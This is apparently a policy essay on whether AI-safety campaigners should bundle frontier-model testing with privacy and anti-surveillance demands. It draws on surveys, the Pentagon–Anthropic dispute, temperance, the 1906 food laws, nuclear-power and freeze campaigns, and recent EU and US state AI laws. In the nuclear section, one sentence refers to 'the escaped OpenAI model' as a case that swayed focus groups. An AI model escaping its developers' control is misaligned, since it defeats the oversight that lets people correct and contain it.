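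In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March Judge Rita Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures while the case continued, rejecting what she called the "Orwellian" idea that the government may brand a company a potential adversary for disagreeing with it, according to Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

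Anthropic's victory didn't settle much. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that an appeals court in Washington, D.C. is hearing a challenge to a separate designation and declined to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions in the meantime. The Pentagon had also finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology by June. A supplier's refusal is weak protection against surveillance when the customer can find another supplier.

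Voters who followed the dispute might decide that the government should interfere less with AI companies, because it punishes them for refusing to help it spy. Or they might want Congress to write Anthropic's limits into law for every supplier. A state senator can't bind the Pentagon, but the testing bill could bar the state's own police from using AI for mass surveillance and keep the office that receives incident reports separate from the police. Voters who fear the state would then gain something from the bill, whereas they gain very little from the RAISE Act.

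There is little sign that the dispute reduced support for regulation. It began in February, and members of the Annenberg centre's panel were about as likely in the summer as in February–March to think the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the first interviews overlapped with the start of the dispute, and many panel members may never have heard of it.

### Putting risk and distrust together

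The 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the two fears might weigh against each other. On a seven-point scale, Americans' trust in governments as parts of the AI system averaged 3.09, slightly lower than the 3.42 for companies. Both averages were below the midpoint.

Suppose a surveillance scandal raises perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers trust in government by 0.3. Using their regression coefficients, predicted support for slowing AI rises by 0.2 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.05 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. If a company is to blame, and trust in AI companies falls by 0.3 rather than trust in government, predicted support rises by 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.14 standard deviations.

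| Invented scandal | Perceived risk | Trust in government | Trust in AI companies | Predicted support for slowing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police misuse AI cameras | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.05 |
| A company secretly sells chats | +0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.14 |
| A company secretly gives chats to the police | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.09 |

On these figures, a scandal about the state still adds a little support, though only about a third as much as one about a company. Support would drop only if trust in government fell more than about three times as far as perceived risk rose (0.49 / 0.16 = 3.1). When a single question about trust replaced the index, the coefficients were 0.51 for risk and 0.08 for trust, and the ratio rose to about six to one.

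These are correlations, and nobody in the survey lived through the scandal in the example. The coefficients compare people who already differed in their trust and fears, and a change in one person's trust or fears may have a different effect. The example also assumes a large rise in perceived risk of 0.2 standard deviations, or about a third of a point. Perceived risk is the average of four answers, one of them about extinction, so if the scandal changed only the answer about personal harm, that answer would have to rise by 1.3 points out of seven.

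The survey also asked about slowing AI, and distrust of the state may matter more for a rule that sends companies' safety reports to a government office. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between trust in government and support for regulating AI, which suggests that distrust may not matter much there either. But none of their proposals included a scandal, and Engagious found conservatives who accepted particular safety measures while distrusting the bureaucracy that would run them. Distrust of the state is therefore a greater risk to the senator's bill if its advertising dwells on police cameras than if it describes what AI companies do with people's chats.

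## Temperance, food safety and nuclear power

Past campaigns show what happens once opponents fight back and allies ask for something in return, which surveys and experiments can't. Three resemble the choice over whether to combine privacy and frontier-risk rules: the American fight against alcohol, the American food laws of 1906, and the resistance to nuclear technology in the 1970s and 1980s. In each, some people joined for a reason the founders hadn't started with, others left, and the results satisfied some allies much better than others.

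### A union that did everything

American women founded the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) in 1874 to fight drink. Milestone Documents' *Address before the Woman's Christian Temperance Union* describes its platform under its first president as one-policy. Frances Willard, president from 1879 until her death in 1898, carried out a broad frame extension under the motto "Do Everything", adding schools, prisons, homelessness, working conditions and votes for women.

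Some members of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union objected that taking up many causes would weaken it, as a river loses force when it splits into many channels. Willard replied in her 1893 speech *The Do Everything Policy* that the Nile is the most useful of rivers because the Egyptians spread its water over as many fields as they can. She also argued that the drink trade had allies, including gambling houses, parts of the press and the political parties, and that a campaign against drink alone would leave them untouched. But she said the union should deal only with the "temperance aspect" that every reform has.

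A strict reading of the limit would have kept the union's purpose intact. For example, a member could have supported better wages because poverty drove men to the saloon, without taking up other labour issues. But in the same speech Willard called prohibition, women's liberation and "Labor's uplift" a "blessed trinity", which sounds like three purposes of equal rank.

Linking temperance to women's suffrage was an effective way to recruit supporters. According to a history textbook from Macmillan, Willard argued as early as 1884 that women needed the vote for "home protection". This gave churchgoing women a reason to want the vote even if equality didn't interest them. By the 1890s the union had 200,000 dues-paying members. Willard was also trying to build a coalition with the Knights of Labor, a workers' organisation, and two small parties, the People's Party and the Prohibition Party.

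Around 1890, a group of women left the union over Frances Willard's party politics, objecting to its support for the Prohibition Party, and formed a rival, the Non-Partisan WCTU. Suffragists grew uneasy too. Frances Willard House's *Continuing Willard's Work* describes a four-page letter that Carrie Chapman Catt, a leader of the national suffrage association, sent to the union in 1899. Catt thanked the union for its hard work but asked it to step back, because the association feared that tying the vote to prohibition would reduce support for suffrage, especially among men. The association judged the connection a net loss even though the union had brought suffrage a large and disciplined membership.

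Willard herself said the work had "tended more toward the liberation of women" than towards the end of the saloon, according to the Macmillan textbook. *Going Dry* (2011), an article in the National Endowment for the Humanities' magazine, *Humanities*, credits the WCTU with bringing millions of women into politics but finds that it did little to move the country towards a ban. The finding about the ban seems slightly unfair. By 1901 every state required schools to teach the dangers of alcohol, largely because of a WCTU campaign, so many of the men who voted against the saloon in the 1910s had sat through those lessons.

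Willard had expected women to win the vote and then use it against drink, but nationally Prohibition came first. The states ratified it in January 1919 and women's suffrage in August 1920.

### One demand and many reasons

The Anti-Saloon League, which started in Ohio in 1893, did more than any other organisation to win Prohibition. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* describes it as non-partisan and devoted to a single issue. It employed lawyers, statisticians and publicists, and took money from John D. Rockefeller and tens of thousands of churches. It never ran its own candidates. It backed any candidate who would vote against the saloon, regardless of his party or whether he drank, and campaigned against the others.

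Suppose a candidate who defends the saloon leads his opponent by 520 votes to 480. If 30 of his voters care most about closing saloons and change sides, he loses by 490 to 510. Humanities reports that in Ohio the Anti-Saloon League targeted seventy legislators who opposed it and drove them all from office, and that it helped defeat the governor in 1905. Frontier-risk rules, by contrast, have many supporters but few who put the issue above all others.

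The League also worked step by step, first promoting "local option" laws, which let the voters of a town or county close their saloons. It did not announce a campaign for a constitutional amendment until 1913, when nearly half the area of the United States was already dry.

People supported the League's single demand for different reasons. Public health reformers disliked what drink did to families, campaigners for honest city government wanted to break the power of saloon owners, and opponents of monopoly disliked the big brewers. Humanities lists labour unions, industrialists, settlement-house workers and African-American leaders among the supporters. The League only needed them to agree about the saloon, though many would have disagreed about almost anything else.

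Willard asked her allies to support a shared programme, but the League asked them only to vote together on one issue. The League therefore had a message bundle and a coalition but no policy package. An AI campaign could copy this by letting privacy groups, unions and churches each give their own reasons for supporting the same testing duty. The League could offer its partners little in return partly because most of them already wanted the saloon closed. It isn't clear that privacy groups want frontier models tested nearly as much.

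Smithsonian Magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler* gives much of the credit for Prohibition to Wheeler, the best-known leader of the Anti-Saloon League. But the League, which campaigned only on alcohol, worked closely with the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which had a wider agenda. Because both groups pushed for the same amendment, comparing them can't fully separate what each contributed.

### The war and the income tax

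In December 1914 the House of Representatives voted 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment, a 51% majority that fell short of the required two-thirds. Three years later it approved the amendment by 282 to 128, or 69%. The Anti-Saloon League's pressure politics might explain how prohibitionists reached half, but something else may have helped them gain the other 18 points.

One possible explanation for the passage of the Prohibition amendment is the First World War, which the United States entered in April 1917. According to Humanities, the amendment would probably have failed without the war. The Anti-Saloon League asked Americans to choose between "Booze or Coal", argued that brewers wasted grain that soldiers needed, and pointed out that Pabst, Schlitz and Blatz were German names. People with doubts kept quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. In August 1917 Congress banned the use of grain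 for distilling, so the country was partly dry before the vote on the amendment.

The other candidate is money. Boudreaux and Pritchard, in *The Price of Prohibition*, point out that taxes on liquor had supplied about a third of federal revenue for decades, and argue that Congress couldn't afford to abolish its own tax base until it had a replacement. The income tax, which dates in its modern form from 1913, became that replacement very suddenly:

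| Year | Income tax | Customs duties and liquor taxes together |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | $71 million | $519 million |
| 1916 | $125 million | $461 million |
| 1917 | $360 million | $510 million |
| 1918 | $2,314 million | $624 million |

Congress passed the act that caused the 1918 jump in October 1917, two months before it sent the amendment to the states. It expected the act to raise $2.5 billion a year, nearly five times what customs duties and liquor taxes had brought in during 1917.

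The theory also explains repeal. Income tax receipts fell by 60% in real terms between 1930 and 1933, as the Depression cut incomes. The Democrats' 1932 platform called for legal alcohol partly to provide "a proper and needed revenue". A House leader of the repeal campaign said in 1934 that repeal would have taken at least ten more years without the revenue argument.

Boudreaux and Pritchard make a good case that the income tax made Prohibition affordable, but this doesn't explain why anybody wanted it, and they accept that voters' convictions mattered. The tax is also hard to separate from the war, because the war was the reason Congress raised income taxes so steeply. The 1916 elections complicate both explanations, because they strengthened the dry side in Congress five months before the country went to war and almost a year before the big tax act. The most plausible account is that the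 League brought the dry side within reach of two-thirds of Congress, and that the war, directly and through taxes, explains the timing. A campaign that copied the League's methods in a quieter decade might not have got beyond a bare majority.

### What the drys' allies got

*The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a commission on alcoholism which found that problem drinking fell substantially in the early years of Prohibition, as did reported deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for public drunkenness. So families who had joined the temperance cause because of a drunken husband or father got some of what they wanted.

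The allies who had joined for other reasons did worse. Many had wanted to close saloons, and they had agreed on a slogan and left the League's lawyers to decide what it meant. Humanities reports that the Volstead Act, which enforced the amendment, was severe enough to surprise its own supporters. In the cities, where support had always been weakest, workers and immigrants came to see the law as aimed at them. James J. Walker, later mayor of New York, complained in 1919 that it took beer from the working man while letting the rich fill their cellars with wine.

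Labour had been one of Willard's three causes, but by 1933 organised labour had allied with the du Ponts and other wealthy industrialists to support repeal. Boudreaux and Pritchard found that both hoped legal liquor would bring in enough tax to reduce the income tax. The repeal coalition was at least as odd a mixture as the League's had been, and it too was united by a single demand.

### Twenty-seven years of pure-food bills

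The coalition behind the food laws of 1906 formed a generation before the novel that usually gets credit for them. *The Long Struggle for the Law*, by Young, a historian of food and drug regulation, dates the first broad pure-food bill in Congress to 1879. Its early backers were businesses. Manufacturers of real strawberry jam were losing customers to a mixture of apple scraps, glucose, coal-tar dye and timothy seeds, and they wanted a law to stop rivals from undercutting them. One jam maker complained of having to manufacture differently for each state. Farmers had similar complaints about margarine and fake honey.

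Consumers joined the campaign for food safety through other organisations. *Pure Food and Drug Movement* describes a coalition of medical societies, women's clubs and temperance groups that pressed several states for food inspection in the 1880s. Nationally, Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, spent years holding these groups together. From 1902 he fed preservatives to volunteers whom the newspapers called the "Poison Squad", and the coverage got people talking about adulterated food. American Heritage's *Who Put the Borax in Dr. Wiley's Butter?* also lists the National Consumers' League and labour unions as supporters.

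The US Food and Drug Administration's list *Activists in the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act Legislative Campaign* shows how widely interest in the campaign extended. It includes the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, a suffrage league, a garment workers' union and the Daughters of the American Revolution. It also includes the wholesale liquor dealers and the makers of patent medicines, because the agency listed everyone with a connection to the campaign, so being listed isn't proof of support.

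Despite this breadth, the bills kept failing. Wiley held three national congresses between 1898 and 1900 to agree on a text. The delegates made progress but couldn't settle disputes between butter and margarine producers, or between distillers of straight whiskey and blenders. When doctors and journalists got controls on patent medicines into the bill, it lost the support of the drug trade. The senator worries about losing supporters in the same way, although the supporters lost here were organised businesses with lobbyists. One version passed the Senate in 1892 and later versions twice passed the House, but no bill got through both chambers. The opponents rarely argued in public and relied on delay.

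The temperance groups did make a small gain in the 1906 Food and Drugs Act. Many patent medicines contained a lot of alcohol, and the act required their labels to state how much.

### Aiming at the heart

Upton Sinclair, a young socialist, spent seven weeks investigating the Chicago stockyards before publishing *The Jungle* (1906), a novel about an immigrant family ruined by the meat industry. He wanted readers to care about the workers. In *The Brass Check*, he later recalled his joke that he had "aimed at the public's heart" and hit it in the stomach. Only a few pages of the novel deal with filthy meat, but Young reports that they cut meat sales in half once government inquiries had confirmed them.

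President Theodore Roosevelt, who was receiving a hundred letters a day about the book, sent Reynolds and Neill to Chicago, where they spent two and a half weeks in the packing houses. Their report, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (1906), shows how attention moved away from the workers. It has a whole section on the treatment of employees. They found girls of sixteen to eighteen who stood for ten hours a day, and women working in rooms kept at 38°F, on floors so wet that they stood in boxes of sawdust. Doctors told them that tuberculosis was unusually common in the yards.

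The two men clearly thought this was wrong in itself, and wrote of the "moral degradation" of thousands of workers. But much of the section connects the workers' troubles to the food. They wrote that men with tuberculosis spat on floors from which others later shovelled up scraps of meat, and that people went straight from the toilet to the sausage meat because there were no washbasins.

At the end come five proposals for legislation:

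1. inspect every carcass after slaughter, and make inspection beforehand optional
2. include goats
3. inspect meat products at every stage, and forbid government labels on anything uninspected
4. let the Secretary of Agriculture set rules on the cleanliness and construction of buildings that handle food
5. ban uninspected meat from trade between states.

The fourth might have given workers drier floors and better air, but none of the five covers hours, wages or injuries. Roosevelt sent the report to Congress on June 4 and asked for a law on inspection and sanitation. On June 30 he signed both the Meat Inspection Act and the Food and Drugs Act. The meat scandal had helped get the older food bill past House leaders who seemed ready to ignore it again.

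Sinclair raised the omission with Roosevelt in person. The president answered that he had the power to remedy bad meat but not bad working conditions. Sinclair urged him to campaign for that power, without success. He concluded that the book had got some walls whitewashed and a few manicurists hired for the women who packed beef in front of visitors, but had left the workers "exactly where they were before".

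Sinclair had a stake in this account, but other evidence supports it. A year later the *New York Herald* sent a reporter and Sinclair's friend Ella Reeve Bloor to take jobs in the yards, and they reported that conditions were worse than ever. The *Herald* never printed the story, other New York papers refused it, and Roosevelt replied that he was too busy to take it up. *The Brass Check* also quotes an account of federal investigators who visited stockyard workers during the First World War and found children without shoes and homes almost without food.

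The silence after 1906 resembles the single action bias that Weber saw in farmers. A simpler explanation is that newspapers sold copies with stories about spoiled meat and had less to sell once the law passed. In 1906 Sinclair signed contracts with two rival papers, one of them to write about New York's working girls, and a reporter for the offended paper told him, "To hell with the working girls".

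Roosevelt expected public interest to fade, after which he thought it would be "not only easy but natural" for Congress to underfund the inspectors. He therefore asked Congress to make the packers pay for inspection through a fee of at most eight cents an animal. Congress put the cost on the Treasury instead, though with a permanent appropriation. Sinclair thought the packers' lobbyists had removed the bill's strongest provisions.

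The way the campaign joined two causes probably doesn't fully explain the workers' disappointment. Roosevelt was describing a real legal limit. Congress could regulate goods that crossed state lines, but courts didn't accept that this allowed it to regulate the factories that made them, and in 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal child labour law on that ground. Even a novel entirely about wages might not have won the stockyard workers a federal law. Roosevelt returned to workers' concerns separately in 1908, in the message to Congress that appears in Schlager Group's *Special Message to Congress on Worker's Compensation*.

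The packers had their own reasons to accept inspection. According to an article on the Marxists Internet Archive, Europeans had stopped buying American meat, and companies feared the scandal would help those who wanted the government to take over the industry. A government stamp could bring customers back, while higher wages would only have cost money, so the packers had a financial reason to settle the public's grievance but not the workers'.

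Campaigners who use concern about data misuse to build support for frontier model testing are in Sinclair's position. They would attract supporters through a harm that people feel in their own lives, and lawmakers could satisfy those supporters by requiring a consent form. Companies might even welcome a clear privacy standard as a way to win back customers, and let the testing requirement die in committee. The WCTU's small success with medicine labels suggests writing the testing requirement into the privacy bill before the scandal passes, as a precaution.

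### Plutonium and the watched citizen

Nuclear technology is the closest parallel to frontier AI, because its critics also feared both a catastrophe and mass surveillance by the state. In the 1970s several governments planned to run power stations on plutonium. Ordinary reactors produce plutonium, and "fast breeder" reactors can produce more of it than they burn. A few kilograms are enough for a bomb. Critics who had already attacked nuclear power over accidents and waste now also asked who would guard the plutonium and how they would do it.

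The American lawyer Russell Ayres raised the question in a 1975 law review article, "Policing Plutonium". The most influential official answer was *Nuclear Power and the Environment*, published in September 1976 by Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. It is known as the Flowers report after the commission's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, who did not oppose the industry and sat part-time on the board of the Atomic Energy Authority.

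The commission argued that a plutonium economy would involve large stores of the material and regular shipments between plants. Security services would have to look for potential thieves, using the usual methods, such as informers and telephone tapping. This surveillance would probably grow slowly as the stocks grew. A single serious theft might then force the state into measures that the public would once have found unacceptable. By that time the country would depend on plutonium for its electricity and be unable to give it up. The commission wanted ministers to weigh this before they committed themselves, and advised against relying on plutonium unless there was no reasonable alternative.

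Robert Jungk, who had earlier written a history of the atomic bomb, went much further in *The Atomic State* (1977). He saw surveillance as part of nuclear technology. A plant that can't tolerate one careless or disloyal person has to screen its workers and control their lives, he argued, and a country full of such plants will end up treating its citizens the same way.

Klaus Traube was a senior manager at the company building the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, West Germany. The domestic intelligence service suspected him of links to terrorists because of a private acquaintance. Around New Year 1976, its agents broke into his house and hid a microphone. He lost his job. In February 1977 the magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation, and the interior minister, Werner Maihofer, soon had to concede that the suspicion was unfounded. Traube became one of the country's best-known critics of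 nuclear power.

His case tied the abstract argument to a real person and publicized it. Because he came from inside the industry, he was hard to dismiss as a frightened layman. The escaped OpenAI model had a similar effect on the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

The surveillance argument brought in people and organisations with no particular interest in reactors. In Britain, Friends of the Earth published *Nuclear Prospects*, a 1976 pamphlet on nuclear power and the individual, in association with the National Council for Civil Liberties and a countryside protection group. In West Germany, people were already arguing about state power because the government was fighting left-wing terrorism with new police powers and screening applicants for public jobs. Many liberals and left-wingers who disliked this now had a reason to see nuclear power stations as part of the same problem.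 When demonstrators travelled to Kalkar in September 1977, police searched a very large number of cars and buses. The searches probably persuaded more of the demonstrators that nuclear power threatened civil liberties than Jungk's book did.

It is hard to say how many people this added to the movement, which was already large. Farmers and winegrowers had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975 because they feared for their crops, two years before the public had heard of Traube. The argument seems to have brought lawyers, journalists and civil libertarians into the coalition more than it increased the size of the crowds.

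The results also varied by country. In Britain, Parliament approved a large new plant for extracting plutonium at Windscale in 1978, after a public inquiry. In West Germany, the industry gave up a similar plant at Wackersdorf in 1989, and in 1991 the German government cancelled the finished Kalkar reactor without running it. Rising costs, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and years of local protest were all major reasons for both German decisions.

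Germany therefore avoided the plutonium economy, but this gave little protection to people who had joined the anti-nuclear campaign because they feared surveillance. In 1998 parliament amended the constitution to let police bug homes in criminal investigations. The most important German privacy victory of the period came from a separate campaign, against the national census, which led the Constitutional Court in 1983 to recognise a right to control one's own personal data.

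Jungk's argument may also be unwelcome to supporters of frontier-risk rules. He wanted no plutonium at all, because he saw the guarding itself as the problem. Applied to AI, this supports a group such as PauseAI better than it supports a senator who wants development to continue under supervision. An opponent of regulation could also use the argument, by accepting the technology and objecting only to the supervision. The senator's best defence is to keep the duties on developers, not users.

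### The freeze and the Mobilization

American campaigners against nuclear weapons tried both a wide agenda and a narrow one within a few years. Mobilization for Survival, a coalition of peace, environmental, religious and community groups formed in 1977, called for abolishing nuclear weapons, banning nuclear power, stopping the arms race and funding human needs. Its reasoning, which resembled Willard's, was that the same money and institutions lay behind all four issues, so people who cared about one should care about the rest.

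In 1980, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg made a much smaller proposal. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It left out nuclear power and welfare budgets, so a Republican who worked at a nuclear plant could sign it. Because both countries would stop, opponents also found it harder to call the plan surrender.

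Polls put support for the freeze at around 70%. In June 1982 perhaps a million people rallied in New York for disarmament. That November, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. Nothing that Mobilization for Survival did under its own four demands drew comparable support, although its organisers helped to plan the New York rally, much as the WCTU had worked beside the League.

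Yet the freeze never happened. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 to 149, after amendments had weakened it, and later that month voted to fund the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Some historians think the movement pushed Reagan towards arms talks with the Soviet Union.

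So a narrow demand can win wide support and still lose, and the Anti-Saloon League's success doesn't prove that single-issue campaigns work. The League had spent two decades showing politicians that its voters would punish them. But most people who liked the freeze were not going to change their vote over it, so a member of Congress could vote for the freeze in early May and for the missile three weeks later at little risk.

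This contrast gives some support to Leicht's fear that a wide AI movement would lose its focus, since the four-part programme never found a mass following. But the comparison is loose because the two campaigns recruited at different times. The freeze campaign took off after Reagan had come to office with a large military build-up and members of his administration had talked about fighting a nuclear war. Mobilization for Survival recruited in the calmer late 1970s and would probably have struggled whatever it demanded.

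### How much three cases can carry

These campaigns are a poor sample because historians remember them for their dramatic results. The Anti-Saloon League looks like a model for single-issue politics partly because historians rarely write about the single-issue leagues that dissolved after two years. *The Jungle* is famous for changing the law by accident. Measuring how often a second grievance builds support for the first would require comparing it with other novels about bad working conditions, which may have had no effect, even by accident.

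The cases aren't fully independent either. The temperance union campaigned for suffrage, prohibition and pure food, so two of the three cases share its habits and contacts. All three predate the internet, and the first two predate scientific polling, so claims about what drew people in rest on membership figures, letters and the recollections of leaders who had reasons to exaggerate.

Each outcome also has a possible explanation other than bundling. The First World War and the income tax may have decided Prohibition, and the export trade and the Constitution help to explain why Congress passed a law on meat but not one to protect workers. Some scholars credit Wiley for the 1906 food law and others credit the women's clubs, while economists have described it as a way for established firms to control their competitors. The Chernobyl accident could explain the outcome for nuclear power in West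 Germany.

A better study would list all the reform campaigns of a period, including the failures, record how many causes each one joined without first looking at its outcome, and then compare the results. The three cases here show that public anger over one grievance can get a law passed while the grievance the campaigners cared about most goes unaddressed, as happened in 1906 within five months of a novel's publication, but they can't show how often this happens.

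## AI laws and campaigns since 2023

Lawmakers have already tried both versions of the senator's bill. The European Union passed one law that limits surveillance and sets duties for the most capable AI models. California and New York wrote frontier-risk laws that leave out personal data. American groups with different grievances have also worked together to protect state AI laws from Congress, and in November 2026 the United States held its first national election in which AI was a prominent issue. All these cases are recent, and several things changed at once in each, so the effect of joining the issues is hard to isolate.

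### Europe's single law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, as a law about particular uses of AI. The European Parliament added duties for the models behind chatbots in 2023. The final Act, in force since August 2024, includes:

- bans on some uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places
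- duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing
- duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Their developers must normally test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

Digital-rights organisations such as European Digital Rights and Access Now campaigned for the surveillance bans. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, pressed for rules on general-purpose models. Some critics of present harms also wanted those rules, because they worried about biased data and about developers passing responsibility to their customers. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group known for its work on surveillance and corporate power, published a brief with more than fifty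 signatories urging the EU not to exempt general-purpose models. Advocates with no special interest in extinction risk therefore helped to get the frontier duties into the Act.

During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, member states sought police exceptions to its limits on surveillance, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most capable models. In the December deal, the Parliament kept binding duties but applied the strictest only to the largest models, and it gave up its complete ban on live facial recognition. It isn't clear whether the two sides traded one concession for the other. The Act also excludes AI used only for national security, so it does little about surveillance by intelligence agencies. Access Now condemned the result as a failure for human rights.

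The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of those models in August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due that month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 the Parliament and member governments agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

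Europe delayed protections against everyday harms such as unfair hiring software, whereas Leicht's argument about broad movements would predict that catastrophic risk is the part that gets dropped. The delay may have had little to do with politics, since the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, and these duties affect thousands of firms while the strictest model duties affect a handful. Alongside the delay, the Commission proposed making it easier for companies to train AI on personal data, which is nearly the opposite of the consent clause that the senator's colleague wants. A package can get rival causes through a legislature together, but lawmakers can still reopen one part later and leave the other alone.

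### Narrow laws in two states

California's SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, had the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and two of the same sponsoring organisations, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The duties changed a great deal:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
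| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Renting computing power | Providers check the identity of customers who buy enough to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation that causes harm | $1 million per violation |

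California's SB 1047 had some support from outside AI safety, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, a concern that a privacy clause would not have addressed.

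Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI that month. One of them, AB 1008, confirmed that personal information inside an AI system still counts as personal information under the state's privacy law. Privacy legislation passed in the same weeks that the frontier bill failed, but nothing suggests that Newsom signed it as a substitute. The 17 laws did not end demand for more, since Wiener introduced a new frontier bill within months.

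After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener based SB 53 on those ideas. Anthropic endorsed the bill, after giving the earlier one only lukewarm approval. The frontier law therefore passed because its duties were weaker, not because it took in more causes.

New York's legislature passed a strong version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That December, Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was trying to make the bill resemble SB 53. The final Act dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of those amounts.

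Supporters of the narrow laws agreed that companies should disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. They left out personal data and eventually dropped any minimum safety standard. No privacy organisation sponsored either California bill. Privacy and child-safety groups were working on their own bills. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a separate law on companion chatbots.

These cases don't show whether a consent clause would have helped, because neither state tried one. A consent clause would not have reduced the burden on AI developers that the governors complained about, but a bill with more organised supporters might have been harder to weaken.

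### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Overriding state law in this way is called preemption.

Opponents came from almost every camp in AI politics. They included the children's media group Common Sense Media, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the privacy group EPIC, 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and groups concerned with frontier risk such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

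Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, tried to split its opponents by agreeing with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version that would exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and faces. Tennessee already had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Critics pointed out that even the exempted laws couldn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and moved to delete the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to do so.

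That margin overstates the agreement, because the ban was certain to lose once the deal collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to delete it. The coalition agreed that states should be free to regulate AI but left open how they should do it. Privacy groups clearly helped defeat the ban, and no one had to add a privacy clause to win their help.

### Why more groups can stop a law than write one

Groups can join a campaign against a bill for different reasons, as long as each prefers the status quo. To campaign for a law, they all have to prefer the same text to the status quo and care enough to spend money and favours on it.

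In this invented example, each group scores four federal proposals from −3 to 3, where 0 means no better or worse than having no federal law:

| Group | Ban on state AI laws | Testing of frontier models | Testing, plus age checks | Testing, plus ban on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | −3 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Artists | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Privacy | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| State governments | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
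| Frontier safety | −2 | +3 | +3 | +1 |

All five groups would fight the ban. Only the frontier-safety groups and, mildly, the privacy groups would campaign for the testing law. Adding age checks to the law would win over the child-safety groups but turn the privacy groups against it. Adding a ban on state laws might win over the industry, but the frontier-safety groups would lose all their partners.

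Deleting the ban from a budget bill took a simple majority in the Senate. An ordinary law must pass both chambers, usually with the support of 60 of the 100 senators, and then needs the president's signature. The 99 votes to delete the ban are therefore weak evidence that the same organisations could pass a testing law together.

### Congress tries again

State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Late that year, supporters of preemption, which would override state AI laws with federal law, tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). *The Coming AI Backlash* reports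 that the White House's AI framework of March 2026 also concentrated on overriding state rules.

The order asked for a federal law that would leave state child-safety rules alone. Neither the order nor Cruz's earlier deal with Blackburn promised the same for state rules on privacy or frontier safety. Both times, supporters of preemption tried to placate child-safety campaigners, whose cause is the hardest to oppose in public. If such an offer succeeds, privacy and frontier-safety groups will be left defending state laws together, which gives them a practical reason to ally even if their members worry about different things.

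In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would bar states from regulating AI development for three years and, in return, require audits of the largest developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft also disappointed one of its intended supporters, a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

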